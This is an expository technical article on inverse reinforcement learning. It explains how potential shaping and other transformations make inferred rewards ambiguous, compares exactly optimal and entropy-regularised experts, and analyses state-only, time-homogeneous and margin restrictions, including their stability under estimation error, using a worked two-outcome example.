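# Restricting the reward class in inverse reinforcement learning: state-only, time-homogeneous and margin assumptions

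## Inverse reinforcement learning and the ambiguity of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL instead starts with the behaviour of an expert, often a person, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed IRL both as a way to acquire skills from demonstrations and as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

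A reward function lets one work out what the expert would do after the environment has changed, whereas copying the expert is simpler but covers only situations like those in the data. Economists also want to predict behaviour after a change, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. One of its examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and so has little record of what drivers do under a lower tax. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed the effects of other tax rates. Another example is a Google Maps model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

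Predictions of this kind are only as good as the inferred reward. Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour equally well but lead to different predictions about what the expert would do elsewhere. Researchers often narrow the candidates before looking at any data by requiring that the reward depend only on the state, stay the same over time, or make the expert's actions better than all others by a fixed margin. How much ambiguity each requirement removes, and what drawbacks it has, depends a good deal on how one models the expert.

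### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The next state is random, with transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) that depend only on the current state s and the action a. A finite-horizon process lasts H stages, numbered h = 1, …, H, and the rewards, the transitions and the agent's behaviour may all differ from stage to stage. An infinite-horizon process never ends, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The finite-horizon formulas below use no discount (γ = 1).

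A reward function gives a number r_h(s,a) to every state, action and stage. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep these numbers between −1 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) with which the agent plays each action. The value V_h(s) of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from stage h onward for an agent who is in state s and follows the policy. The Q-value is the same quantity for an agent who first plays a and only then follows the policy:

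Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s'), with V_{H+1} = 0.

The advantage of action a in state s at stage h is A_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s). A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage at any state and stage, meaning that deviating from it for a single step would never increase the expected return.

In a small example, an agent starts in state s0 and chooses between two actions, a1 and a2. Each leads to one of two absorbing states, s+ and s−, which the agent never leaves. Action a1 leads to s+ with probability 0.55, and a2 leads to s+ with probability 0.5. The process lasts two stages, and the reward is 0 in s0, 1 in s+ and −1 in s−. At s0, the Q-value of a1 is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and the Q-value of a2 is 0. If the expert always plays a1, the value of s0 is 0.1, the advantage of a1 is 0, and the advantage of a2 is −0.1, so the expert is optimal by a small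 margin. This example has the same structure as an environment that Metelli and colleagues use, and it illustrates most of what follows.

### One behaviour, many rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and the task is to find which rewards make an expert's policy optimal in a given environment. The feasible set contains every bounded reward that does this. Its definition assumes that the environment and the policy are known exactly, so even infinite data from the same expert in the same environment would not remove the remaining ambiguity.

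The feasible set always contains some useless rewards. If the reward is constant, every policy collects the same total, so every advantage is zero and every expert is optimal. Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed.

Rescaling is another source of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every advantage by the same number and changes no sign, so an optimal policy stays optimal. A convention can remove this ambiguity. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) admits only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one over all state–action pairs. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward, but still allows a constant reward that spreads the total evenly over all pairs.

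The most important source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function φ of the state, the potential, and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · φ(s').

Along any path the added terms cancel one another. The first step adds φ(s_0) and subtracts γφ(s_1), the second adds γφ(s_1) and subtracts γ²φ(s_2), and so on, until only φ(s_0) is left. Every policy therefore gains the same amount from a given starting state, and their ranking cannot change. With a finite horizon the potential may differ from stage to stage, provided it is zero after the last one. (Some authors write the shaping term with the opposite sign. The family of rewards is the same, since φ is arbitrary.)

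In the two-outcome example, let the potential be 0 at the start and, at stage 2, −1 in s+ and +1 in s−. The stage 2 rewards of 1 and −1 then both become 0. At stage 1 the expected next potential under a1 is −0.55 + 0.45 = −0.1, so subtracting it raises the reward of a1 from 0 to 0.1. Under a2 the expected potential is 0, so the reward stays the same. The new reward gives 0.1 for playing a1 and no reward for where the agent ends up. The Q-values at the start are still 0.1 for a1 and 0 for a2.

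So there is an "outcome reward", under which s+ is good and s− is bad, and an "action reward", under which a1 is good in itself. No amount of observing this expert in this environment can distinguish them, but they can predict different behavior if the environment changes. Suppose a2 now leads to s+ with probability 0.9. Under the outcome reward, the Q-value of a2 rises to 0.8 and the expert should switch to it, whereas under the action reward the expert keeps choosing a1.

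Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that positive linear transformations and potential shaping preserve optimal policies, and that any other transformation may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the environment. This list covers only changes that are safe in every environment, whereas an IRL problem usually concerns one, so it leaves out some of the ambiguity in IRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that shaping does not produce all the rewards that fit a given policy when the transitions are fixed. For instance, if we take the outcome reward and lower the immediate reward of a2 at the start by any amount the bounds allow, a1 remains optimal, although this change is neither a shaping nor a rescaling.

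### Two models of the expert

Lowering the reward of a2 goes unnoticed because an exactly optimal expert reveals so little. Such an expert plays only actions of highest expected return. Seeing a1 at the start therefore yields an inequality: the Q-value of a1 is at least that of a2. If the rewards in s+ and s− do not depend on the action, and if g stands for r_1(s0,a1) − r_1(s0,a2) and D for r_2(s+) − r_2(s−), the inequality is

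g + 0.05 · D ≥ 0.

The outcome reward has g = 0 and D = 2, the action reward has g = 0.1 and D = 0, and a constant reward has g = D = 0. All three pass, as does half of the plane.

The entropy-regularised expert plays every action with some probability, and better actions more often. Formally, the expert maximises expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ > 0, for the entropy (the randomness) of the policy. The best policy is then a softmax:

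π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_{a'} exp(Q(s,a')/λ),

where the Q-values now include the future entropy bonuses. As λ goes to zero, the expert becomes exactly optimal. Taking logarithms turns each pair of observed probabilities into an equation:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') = λ · log( π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the expert in the two-outcome example plays a1 about 73% of the time. The logarithm of 73/27 is close to 1, so g + 0.05 · D = 0.1. (The bonus at stage 2 is the same in s+ and s−, so it cancels.) The rewards that fit now form a line instead of a half-plane. This excludes the constant reward, which would make the expert play a1 half the time, and the doubled outcome reward, which would raise the frequency of a1 to 88%. Ruling out the doubled reward requires knowing λ, as Cao and colleagues assume. Otherwise, doubling both λ and the reward would leave the policy unchanged, and the scale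 of the reward would again be undetermined.

However, the outcome reward and the action reward both lie on the line, so the ambiguity from shaping remains. A softmax depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also stresses. Kang (2026) uses this in a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping by φ adds φ(s) to every Q-value in state s, and this shared term cancels in the softmax.

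Two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by a potential shaping, a result that Kang traces to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues show why this is plausible by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions per state, a reward that does not vary with time has n·k unknown numbers. The policy gives only n·(k−1) independent equations, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, which can be set to any value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to finite horizons and very general state and action spaces, except that the reward is also free at state–action pairs the expert never visits.

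Econometricians derive the same formula without an entropy bonus. Their agent maximises exactly, but each action carries a random private payoff that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, for a suitable distribution of these payoffs and λ = 1, the two accounts give the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot distinguish them from behavioural data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) separately treats a closely related model, the "Boltzmann-rational" expert. This expert also uses a softmax, but over the advantages of the exactly optimal policy, as if all later choices would be free of noise.

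### Three restrictions on the reward

Skalse and colleagues remark that researchers usually respond to ambiguity by adding assumptions until the data determine the reward. Here each assumption defines a reward class, the set of rewards one is willing to consider before seeing any data. The restricted feasible set is the part of the feasible set that lies in this class.

A **state-only** reward satisfies

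r_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a') for all s, a, a' and h.

A state-only reward is appealing partly because it has fewer unknowns. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 stages, an unrestricted reward has 800 unknowns and a state-only reward has 200. The more interesting argument is that a goal should concern the state of the world rather than the actions taken to reach it. A person who walks to the kitchen wants to be there, or wants the coffee, and doesn't particularly value the walking. In the two-outcome example, the restriction rules out the action reward and keeps the outcome reward, whose prediction changes sensibly when the environment does. Adversarial IRL, a method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from a learner's, applies the same idea. It splits its learned score into a state-only part, meant to transfer to new environments, and a shaping part, meant to absorb everything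 else. Kang notes that the ambiguity returns if the transferable part may also depend on the action.

The state-only assumption is still a claim about the expert, and it can be false. Some actions are undesirable in themselves, and a state-only reward can't represent that unless the state description includes it.

A **time-homogeneous** reward satisfies

r_h(s,a) = r_{h'}(s,a) for all s, a, h and h'.

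The time-homogeneity assumption matters for finite horizons, since the reward in the usual infinite-horizon setting is already constant over time. It reduces the 800 unknowns to 40 and expresses the idea that a preference should not depend on time. If the two-outcome example had a third stage, one reward could give 0.5 in s+ and −0.5 in s− at both later stages, and another could give 1 and −1 at stage 2 and nothing at stage 3. Both lead to the same choice at the start, but the assumption excludes the second because it changes between stages.

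A **β-margin** reward makes every action that the expert does not take worse by at least a fixed β > 0:

A_h(s,a) ≤ −β for every action a that the expert does not play.

Here β always means the margin, although several of the works above use it for other things, such as the discount factor. The margin assumption is meant to exclude trivial rewards. A constant reward makes all advantages zero and so leaves no margin. The assumption also excludes rewards so small that the expert's choice of action hardly matters. The idea comes from Ng and Russell, who suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones. Metelli and colleagues use a weaker version that also allows exact ties, and therefore allows the constant reward.

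Unlike the other two restrictions, the margin assumption is a condition on advantages, which shaping does not change. The outcome reward and the action reward both give a margin of 0.1 at the start state, so no choice of β can separate them there. A margin assumption rules out constant and very small rewards, but ruling out shaped rewards requires restricting the form of the reward itself.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

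Papers that adopt one of these restrictions tend to examine whether it makes the reward unique. This is one of three questions about a restriction, and their answers can differ.

A restricted reward class may contain no reward that fits the expert's behaviour. If the expert is exactly optimal, this cannot happen under the state-only and time-homogeneous restrictions, because the zero reward satisfies both and fits any expert. A margin that forbids ties excludes the zero reward and may exclude every other reward that fits. For an entropy-regularised expert, each observed probability imposes an equation and the restriction removes unknowns, so the system can have more equations than unknowns and need not have a solution. An empty restricted feasible set means that the assumption about the reward or the assumption about the expert is wrong, but it does not show which.

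Under the exactly optimal model, a non-constant state-only or time-homogeneous reward that fits is never the only one, because halving it gives another reward that fits. Under the entropy-regularised model, the reward can at best be identified up to a constant, meaning that any two rewards in the restricted feasible set differ by the same number everywhere. This does not guarantee that the set contains any reward at all. For two entropy-regularised experts who share a reward but act in sufficiently different environments, Cao and colleagues prove that the common reward "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant".

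Some applications also don't need a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result for the intended use. Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the two-outcome example can use either the outcome reward or the action reward. But the two rewards lead to different predictions of behaviour after a2 has improved.

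Restricting the reward class can make the feasible set unstable under estimation error. In practice, one estimates the transitions and the expert's policy from samples, and small errors in these estimates should cause only small errors in the answer. Metelli and colleagues compare sets of rewards using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. A feasible set is stable if a small error in the estimates moves it only a small distance. They prove that the unrestricted feasible set is stable, and for each of the three restrictions they give an example in which the restricted set is not. In their state-only example, the distance is at least 1, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, however small the error in the transitions.

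Those examples concern exactly optimal experts, and the difficulty is different for entropy-regularised ones. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reward enters the policy only implicitly, through the equations that link present and future values, so one has to control how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward. Cao and colleagues observe that their uniqueness results reduce to inverting a system of linear equations. Such a system may have exactly one solution, up to a constant, but be so close to having many that a small error in the estimates produces a large error in the reward.

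## The set of all compatible rewards, without restrictions

To judge what a restriction removes, we need to know what the unrestricted feasible set contains and how errors in the estimated environment change it. Both models of the expert give a formula for all compatible rewards. Each formula contains an arbitrary function of the state, but the two differ in how much the expert's behaviour determines the rest of the reward.

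### Rewards that fit an exactly optimal expert

Rearranging the definitions of the Q-value and the advantage gives

r_h(s,a) = A_h(s,a) + V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s').

This holds for any reward and any policy. If the policy is optimal, no advantage is positive. The advantages of the actions the expert plays must also average to zero, because V_h(s) is the average of the Q-values under the expert's own policy. Numbers that are never positive and average to zero are all zero, so only actions the expert never plays can have a negative advantage. Writing Δ_h(s,a) ≥ 0 for the size of that shortfall, every feasible reward has the form

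r_h(s,a) = −Δ_h(s,a) · 1{expert never plays a} + V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s').

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds in state s at stage h, and 0 otherwise.

Conversely, for any numbers V_h(s) with V_{H+1} = 0 and any Δ_h(s,a) ≥ 0, the formula gives a reward under which the expert is optimal. At the last stage, every action the expert plays earns V_H(s), so V_H is the expert's value there. One stage earlier, the expected next value cancels the last term of the formula, so the Q-value is V_h(s) for every action the expert plays and V_h(s) − Δ_h(s,a) for every other action. Repeating this back to stage 1 shows that V is the expert's value function and that no deviation helps. The feasible set is therefore the set of all rewards of this form that stay between −1 and 1.

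Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated this finite-horizon form, and Metelli and colleagues build on it. (Both papers write A for the nonnegative shortfall, which has the opposite sign to the advantage here. Lindner and colleagues also print a plus before the last term, where the derivation gives a minus.)

The V terms are a potential shaping with V as the potential. So one can build any feasible reward by giving the expert's actions zero reward and every other action a penalty of Δ, then shaping the result. In the two-outcome example with a 0.55 chance of s+ under a1, the outcome reward and the action reward have the same penalty of 0.1 on a2 and the same value of 0.1 at the start. They differ only in V_2, which is 1 in s+ and −1 in s− for the outcome reward and 0 in both states for the action reward.

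If an exactly optimal expert plays a single action in each state and stage, its behaviour fixes the sign of each shortfall Δ but does not reduce the dimension of the set of compatible rewards. With n states, k actions and H stages, a reward has nkH unknown numbers. There are nH free values V and n(k−1)H free shortfalls Δ, which also total nkH. In the earlier case of 10 states, 4 actions and 20 stages, that is 200 values and 600 shortfalls for 800 unknowns.

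An expert who randomises reveals a little more about the reward. If the expert plays three actions in some state, all three have the same Q-value, so two of the shortfalls there must be zero and the count drops by two.

### Rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert

For the entropy-regularised expert, the observed probabilities replace the unknown shortfalls. The softmax formula is equivalent to

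λ · log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with V(s) = λ · log Σ_{a'} exp(Q(s,a')/λ).

Here V is the expert's value including the entropy bonuses. In the infinite-horizon setting, Q(s,a) is the reward f(s,a) plus γ times the expected next value. Solving for the reward gives the formula in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues:

f(s,a) = λ · log π(a|s) − γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · v(s') + v(s).

The theorem assumes that every action has positive probability and that λ, γ and the transitions are known. It strengthens the rearrangement by stating that, for every function v of the state, this f is the only reward that produces both the policy π and the value function v.

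Half of the proof is a substitution. If v gives the value of future states, the formula makes each Q-value equal to λ · log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting these Q-values into the expression for V gives v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the expression equals v(s).

Cao and colleagues must still show that no other value function could belong to the same reward. They take the difference between the true value and v and look at the state where it is smallest. Jensen's inequality, applied to an average of exponentials, shows that the difference there is at least γ times a weighted average of the differences in all states, and hence at least γ times the smallest difference. Because γ is below 1, the smallest difference can't be negative. The mirror-image argument shows that the largest can't be positive, so the two functions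 are equal.

The compatible rewards thus have one free number, v(s), for each of the n states. Adding a constant c to v adds (1−γ)c to every reward, so one of these n degrees of freedom only shifts all rewards equally. The other n−1 change the relative rewards of states and actions, so an assumption that identifies the reward up to a constant must determine all of them.

Cao and colleagues give the same formula for finite horizons, with a separate v for each stage. If there is no reward after the last stage, v is zero after that stage, which leaves nH free numbers. In the case with 800 unknowns, the entropy-regularised expert's policy removes 600 degrees of freedom and leaves 200, whereas the policy of an exactly optimal expert who never randomises constrains the 800 unknowns only through inequalities.

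Setting v = 0 gives the simplest compatible reward, λ · log π(a|s). If, as before, λ is 0.1 and the expert plays a1 about 73% of the time, this reward is about −0.03 for a1 and −0.13 for a2, a difference of 0.1. In s+ and s−, where the expert plays both actions equally often, it is about −0.07 for each. Like the action reward, it attributes the expert's preference entirely to the action rather than the outcome.

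A reward equal to the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy only restates that policy, so it is a poor basis for predictions in a new environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for a common method that looks for the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal. If the reward class consists of such log-probabilities, the method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is ordinary imitation.

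### How far an estimation error moves the set

Write p̂ and π̂ for the estimated transitions and policy. Metelli and colleagues measure the error for an exactly optimal expert by

ρ = max over s, a, h of (H−h+1) · ( |1{π_h(a|s) = 0} − 1{π̂_h(a|s) = 0}| + Σ_{s'} |p_h(s'|s,a) − p̂_h(s'|s,a)| ).

The first term in the large brackets is 1 if the estimate is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action, and 0 otherwise. The second adds up the errors in the transition probabilities. The factor in front is the number of stages left, since a mistake early on can affect more future reward. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the Hausdorff distance between the true and the estimated feasible set is at most

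2ρ / (1 + ρ).

A small error therefore moves the set by at most about 2ρ, whatever the environment.

The proof takes any reward in the true set, written in the explicit form, and keeps its V and Δ but substitutes the estimated transitions and policy into the formula. The resulting reward makes the estimated expert optimal, because every reward of this form makes the policy in the formula optimal. It differs from the original reward only by the error in the expected next value, plus a shortfall wherever the two policies differ in which actions the expert plays. Let e be the largest such difference.

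The new reward may lie outside the range from −1 to 1, a problem that earlier error bounds, including the one by Lindner and colleagues, left unresolved. Metelli and colleagues give a ten-stage example in which a badly wrong estimate of the transitions turns a reward of 0 into −9. To fix this, they divide the whole reward by 1 + e, which brings it back into range and keeps an exactly optimal expert optimal. The shift and the rescaling together change the reward by at most 2e/(1+e). The same argument works from the estimated set back to the true one.

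The last step is to show that e is at most ρ, and the published proof contains a small error here. It assumes that a shortfall at stage h is at most H−h+1, which is 1 at the last stage. But an expert's action can earn 1 there while another action earns −1, a shortfall of 2. The theorem still holds. The zero reward belongs to both sets and lies within 1 of every bounded reward, so the Hausdorff distance never exceeds 1. The shortfall matters only if the two policies differ on some action, in which case both ρ and the bound are at least 1.

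The guarantee is informative only when ρ is below 1, which requires the estimate to be right about every action the expert plays. How often the expert plays each action doesn't matter, because an exactly optimal expert mixes only between actions of equal Q-value. A 50/50 mixture and a 99/1 mixture therefore imply the same equality.

The set of feasible rewards can change sharply when the expert plays an action very rarely instead of never. Metelli and colleagues compare an expert who always plays a0 with one who, in a single state and stage, also plays another action with a small probability. Both actions lead to the same next state. For the first expert, a reward of 1 for a0 and −1 for the other action is feasible. For the second, the two rewards must be equal, so the closest feasible pair is 0 and 0, at a distance of 1, however small the probability of the other action. Even the unrestricted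 feasible set is therefore stable only under errors in the transitions, and under errors in the policy that leave the set of played actions unchanged.

The earlier bound by Lindner and colleagues multiplied the shortfall by the difference in probability, |π − π̂|. For deterministic policies that difference is 0 or 1, so the two measures agree. For an expert who randomises, the bound is too optimistic. In the example just given, a 1% probability would seem to barely change the reward.

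To avoid missing actions the expert rarely plays, Metelli and colleagues assume that every action the expert plays has at least a known minimum probability. They prove that the number of samples needed grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero. An action with a 1% probability has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 visits to the state. If the expert is known to be deterministic, one visit to each state at each stage is enough.

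Estimating the transitions usually takes most of the samples. Suppose a learner already knows the expert's policy and can query any state, action and stage to observe a random next state. Metelli and colleagues show that, in the worst environments, any algorithm needs on the order of H³nk · (log(1/δ) + n)/η² samples to bring the Hausdorff distance below η with probability at least 1−δ. Sampling every combination equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. If the transitions are the same at every stage, H³ becomes H². The n inside the brackets arises because the feasible set contains rewards with very different value functions, and the estimate has to be accurate for the least favourable one. The guarantee also carries over to behaviour, because if two rewards differ by at most η everywhere, a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2Hη in value under the other.

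Theorem 3.2 does not apply directly to the entropy-regularised expert. Dividing a reward by 1 + e keeps an exactly optimal expert optimal, but it would make an entropy-regularised expert choose more randomly than observed. If two rewards share the same v, the formula of Cao and colleagues still bounds their difference by λ · |log π − log π̂| plus γ times the error in the expected value of v. Action frequencies now matter, especially small ones. With λ = 0.1, mistaking a probability of 1% for 0.5% changes the reward by 0.07, and an action missing from the sample gets an estimated reward of minus infinity.

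Stronger assumptions about the reward allow sharper results. For rewards linear in known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the coefficients falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The result assumes that the environment is known, and its error measure gives little weight to combinations of coefficients that the demonstrations reveal little about.

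### Repairing a reward in the two-outcome example

The two-outcome example shows how small the necessary change can be. As before, there are two stages and the expert always plays a1. The true probability that a1 leads to s+ is now 1/2 + ε/4, but the estimate is 1/2 − ε/4. (The earlier figure of 0.55 corresponds to ε = 0.2.) The estimate for a2 is correct. The total error in a1's transition probabilities is ε.

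Take the outcome reward again. In the true environment the Q-value of a1 is ε/2 and that of a2 is 0, so the expert is optimal. Under the estimate, the Q-value of a1 is −ε/2, and the same reward says that the expert should have played a2. To restore optimality, raise the first-stage reward of a1 by ε/4 and lower that of a2 by ε/4. For ε = 0.1, each changes by 0.025:

| Environment and reward | Reward of a1 | Reward of a2 | Q-value of a1 | Q-value of a2 |
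|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Estimated, outcome reward | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Estimated, adjusted reward | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

After the adjustment, the two actions have equal value, which is enough for optimality. The rewards in s+ and s− stay at 1 and −1, so the adjusted reward still describes an agent who cares almost entirely about the outcome.

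Other feasible rewards need a slightly larger change. The worst case is a reward under which a1 and a2 tie in the true environment while s+ and s− are as far apart as possible. If all rewards can change, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 2ε/(4+ε), or just under 0.05 for ε = 0.1. Theorem 3.2 gives a much looser bound of one third, since ρ is 0.2 here.

With an entropy-regularised expert, the observed frequencies fix the difference between the Q-values at 0.05, so a tie would not be enough (for λ = 0.1, this expert plays a1 about 62% of the time). If the rewards in s+ and s− stay the same, the first-stage rewards must differ by 0.1, or 0.05 in each direction. This adjustment is twice the previous one, but it still shrinks in proportion to ε.

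In both cases the repair changes the reward of one action at one stage and leaves everything else fixed. A state-only reward must give a1 and a2 the same reward at the start, so the rewards in s+ and s− have to compensate for the whole error, and for an exactly optimal expert this produces the jump mentioned earlier. Metelli and colleagues argue that without a bound like theirs, one cannot efficiently recover a restricted feasible set by estimating the transitions. They add that this limitation comes from posing the problem in that way and does not make state-only rewards unlearnable in general. With a time-homogeneous reward, changing an action's reward at one stage changes it at every stage. A margin assumption that forbids ties requires a larger adjustment, which the bounds on the reward may not allow.

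## State-only rewards when the expert is exactly optimal

Under a state-only reward, an expert can prefer one action to another only because of the states it leads to. The expert is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Some of the expert's choices impose no inequality, and others impose one that a tiny error in the transitions can reverse.

### A linear condition on the reward

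Take the infinite-horizon setting with discount factor γ and an expert who plays a single action in each state. Let R be the list of the n state rewards. Let P_E be the table whose row for state s holds the transition probabilities of the expert's action in s, and let P_a be the same table for another action a. The expert's value in a state is the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

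V = R + γP_E V, and therefore V = (I − γP_E)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. (The inverse exists because γ is below 1.) The expert is optimal if no single deviation helps, which means that for every state s and action a

R(s) + γ(P_E V)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s).

The reward R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

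where the inequality must hold in every row. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives this as the theorem of Ng and Russell, who call the expert's action a1 in every state, which is only a choice of labels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in the same way, and Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves it state by state.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_E + γ²P_E² + …, so its entry for states s and s' is the expected number of visits to s' by an expert who starts in s, with later visits discounted. Each row of the condition compares the states the expert will visit after its own action with those it would visit after one deviation, and weights the difference by the rewards.

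In the two-outcome example, where a1 leads to s+ with probability 0.55 and a2 with probability 0.5, let γ be 0.9. An agent in s+ stays there forever, so the value of s+ is 10·R(s+), and likewise for s−. The row for the start state then reads

0.05 · 10 · (R(s+) − R(s−)) ≥ 0,

or simply R(s+) ≥ R(s−). The reward in the start state drops out because the agent never returns there. In s+ and s− both actions do the same thing, so those rows read 0 ≥ 0.

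Constant rewards always satisfy the condition, because the rows of P_E and P_a both sum to one, which makes the left side zero. The restricted feasible set is therefore never empty here, so finding a state-only reward that fits is no evidence that the expert's own reward is state-only.

Sometimes the only state-only rewards that fit an expert's behaviour are constant. Suppose an expert can stay in the kitchen, stay in the study, or walk from either room to the other, and always walks. Leaving the kitchen is optimal only if the study has at least as high a value, and leaving the study is optimal only if the kitchen does. The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the two rewards. Under every state-only reward that fits, the expert is indifferent between walking and staying. A reward that depends on the action can explain the walking by giving 1 for walking and 0 for staying. To check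 for this problem, one can find the state-only reward that gives the expert's actions the largest total advantage over the alternatives, which is close to the objective Ng and Russell used to choose among rewards. If the largest total is zero, no state-only reward explains why the expert chose its actions over the alternatives.

The restriction removes much of the ambiguity from potential shaping, though not necessarily all of it. If we shape a state-only reward with a potential φ, the result is state-only exactly when the expected next potential, Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · φ(s'), is the same for every action in a given state. In the two-outcome example this requires φ(s+) = φ(s−), which rules out the shaping that turned the outcome reward into the action reward. Batra proves that the state-only rewards under which every action is optimal everywhere form a linear space, and that adding one of them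 to any other reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged. These rewards are the shapings of the zero reward that remain state-only. The space always contains the constant rewards, and it contains only those if the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

For an exactly optimal expert, however, most of the remaining ambiguity does not come from shaping. Restricting rewards to depend only on the state reduces the dimension of the set of possible rewards from nk to n. If some state-only reward satisfies every inequality strictly, the expert's behaviour does not reduce the dimension further, just as with unrestricted rewards.

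### Choices that reveal nothing

If two actions in a state have the same transition probabilities, they have the same Q-value under every state-only reward. An expert who always whistles on the way to the kitchen may strongly prefer whistling, but if whistling doesn't affect where the expert ends up, the inequality comparing it with walking in silence is 0 ≥ 0. Every state-only reward satisfies this inequality, and none makes whistling strictly better. One of Batra's examples has two states. In state 0, both actions lead to each state with probability 1/2, and state 1 has only one action, so every state-only reward fits every expert, however much data one collects.

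Adding the whistling to the state description would solve this, but if we added every action, the state-only restriction would exclude very little.

A finite horizon adds a less obvious limit. Repeating the derivation stage by stage gives

Σ_{s'} ( p_h(s'|s,expert's action) − p_h(s'|s,a) ) · V_{h+1}(s') ≥ 0.

At the last stage, the inequality is 0 ≥ 0 in every state, because Metelli and colleagues define V_{H+1} as zero. The agent collects r_H(s) whichever action it takes, and the process ends before it can collect a reward in the next state, so even an action that certainly leads somewhere terrible doesn't lower its return. In a one-stage problem, a state-only reward therefore can't explain why the expert chose one action over another.

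The reward at the first stage also does not affect behaviour, because the agent receives it before its first action has any effect. In the earlier case of 10 states, 4 actions and 20 stages, 10 of the 200 unknown rewards therefore never affect a choice. The 30 last-stage comparisons between the expert's action and an alternative, out of 600 in total, carry no information.

The expert's last action becomes informative about the reward if the agent collects a terminal reward in the state it reaches after that action, or if each step's reward depends on the state the agent enters instead of the one it leaves. Papers differ on these conventions.

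### A small error that reverses the preference

In the two-stage version of the two-outcome example, only the first choice is informative. As in the repair described earlier, the true probability that a1 leads to s+ is 1/2 + ε/4, and the estimated probability is 1/2 − ε/4. For a2, the true and estimated probabilities are both 1/2. The expert always plays a1. This is the state-only counterexample of Metelli and colleagues.

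In the true environment, a1 is optimal if

r_1(s0) + (1/2 + ε/4) · r_2(s+) + (1/2 − ε/4) · r_2(s−) ≥ r_1(s0) + (1/2) · r_2(s+) + (1/2) · r_2(s−).

Everything cancels except (ε/4) · (r_2(s+) − r_2(s−)) ≥ 0, so the true restricted set requires

r_2(s+) ≥ r_2(s−).

In the estimated environment the sign of ε changes, so the estimated set requires

r_2(s+) ≤ r_2(s−).

Neither condition depends on the size of ε. The outcome reward, which is 1 in s+ and −1 in s−, belongs to the true set. Moving it into the estimated set requires lowering the reward in s+ and raising the reward in s− until they are equal. The smallest such change sets both to 0, changing each by 1. The outcome reward is therefore at distance 1 from the nearest estimated reward, which makes the expert indifferent.

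Metelli and colleagues conclude that the Hausdorff distance is at least 1. It is exactly 1, because the zero reward again belongs to both sets and so the distance cannot exceed 1.

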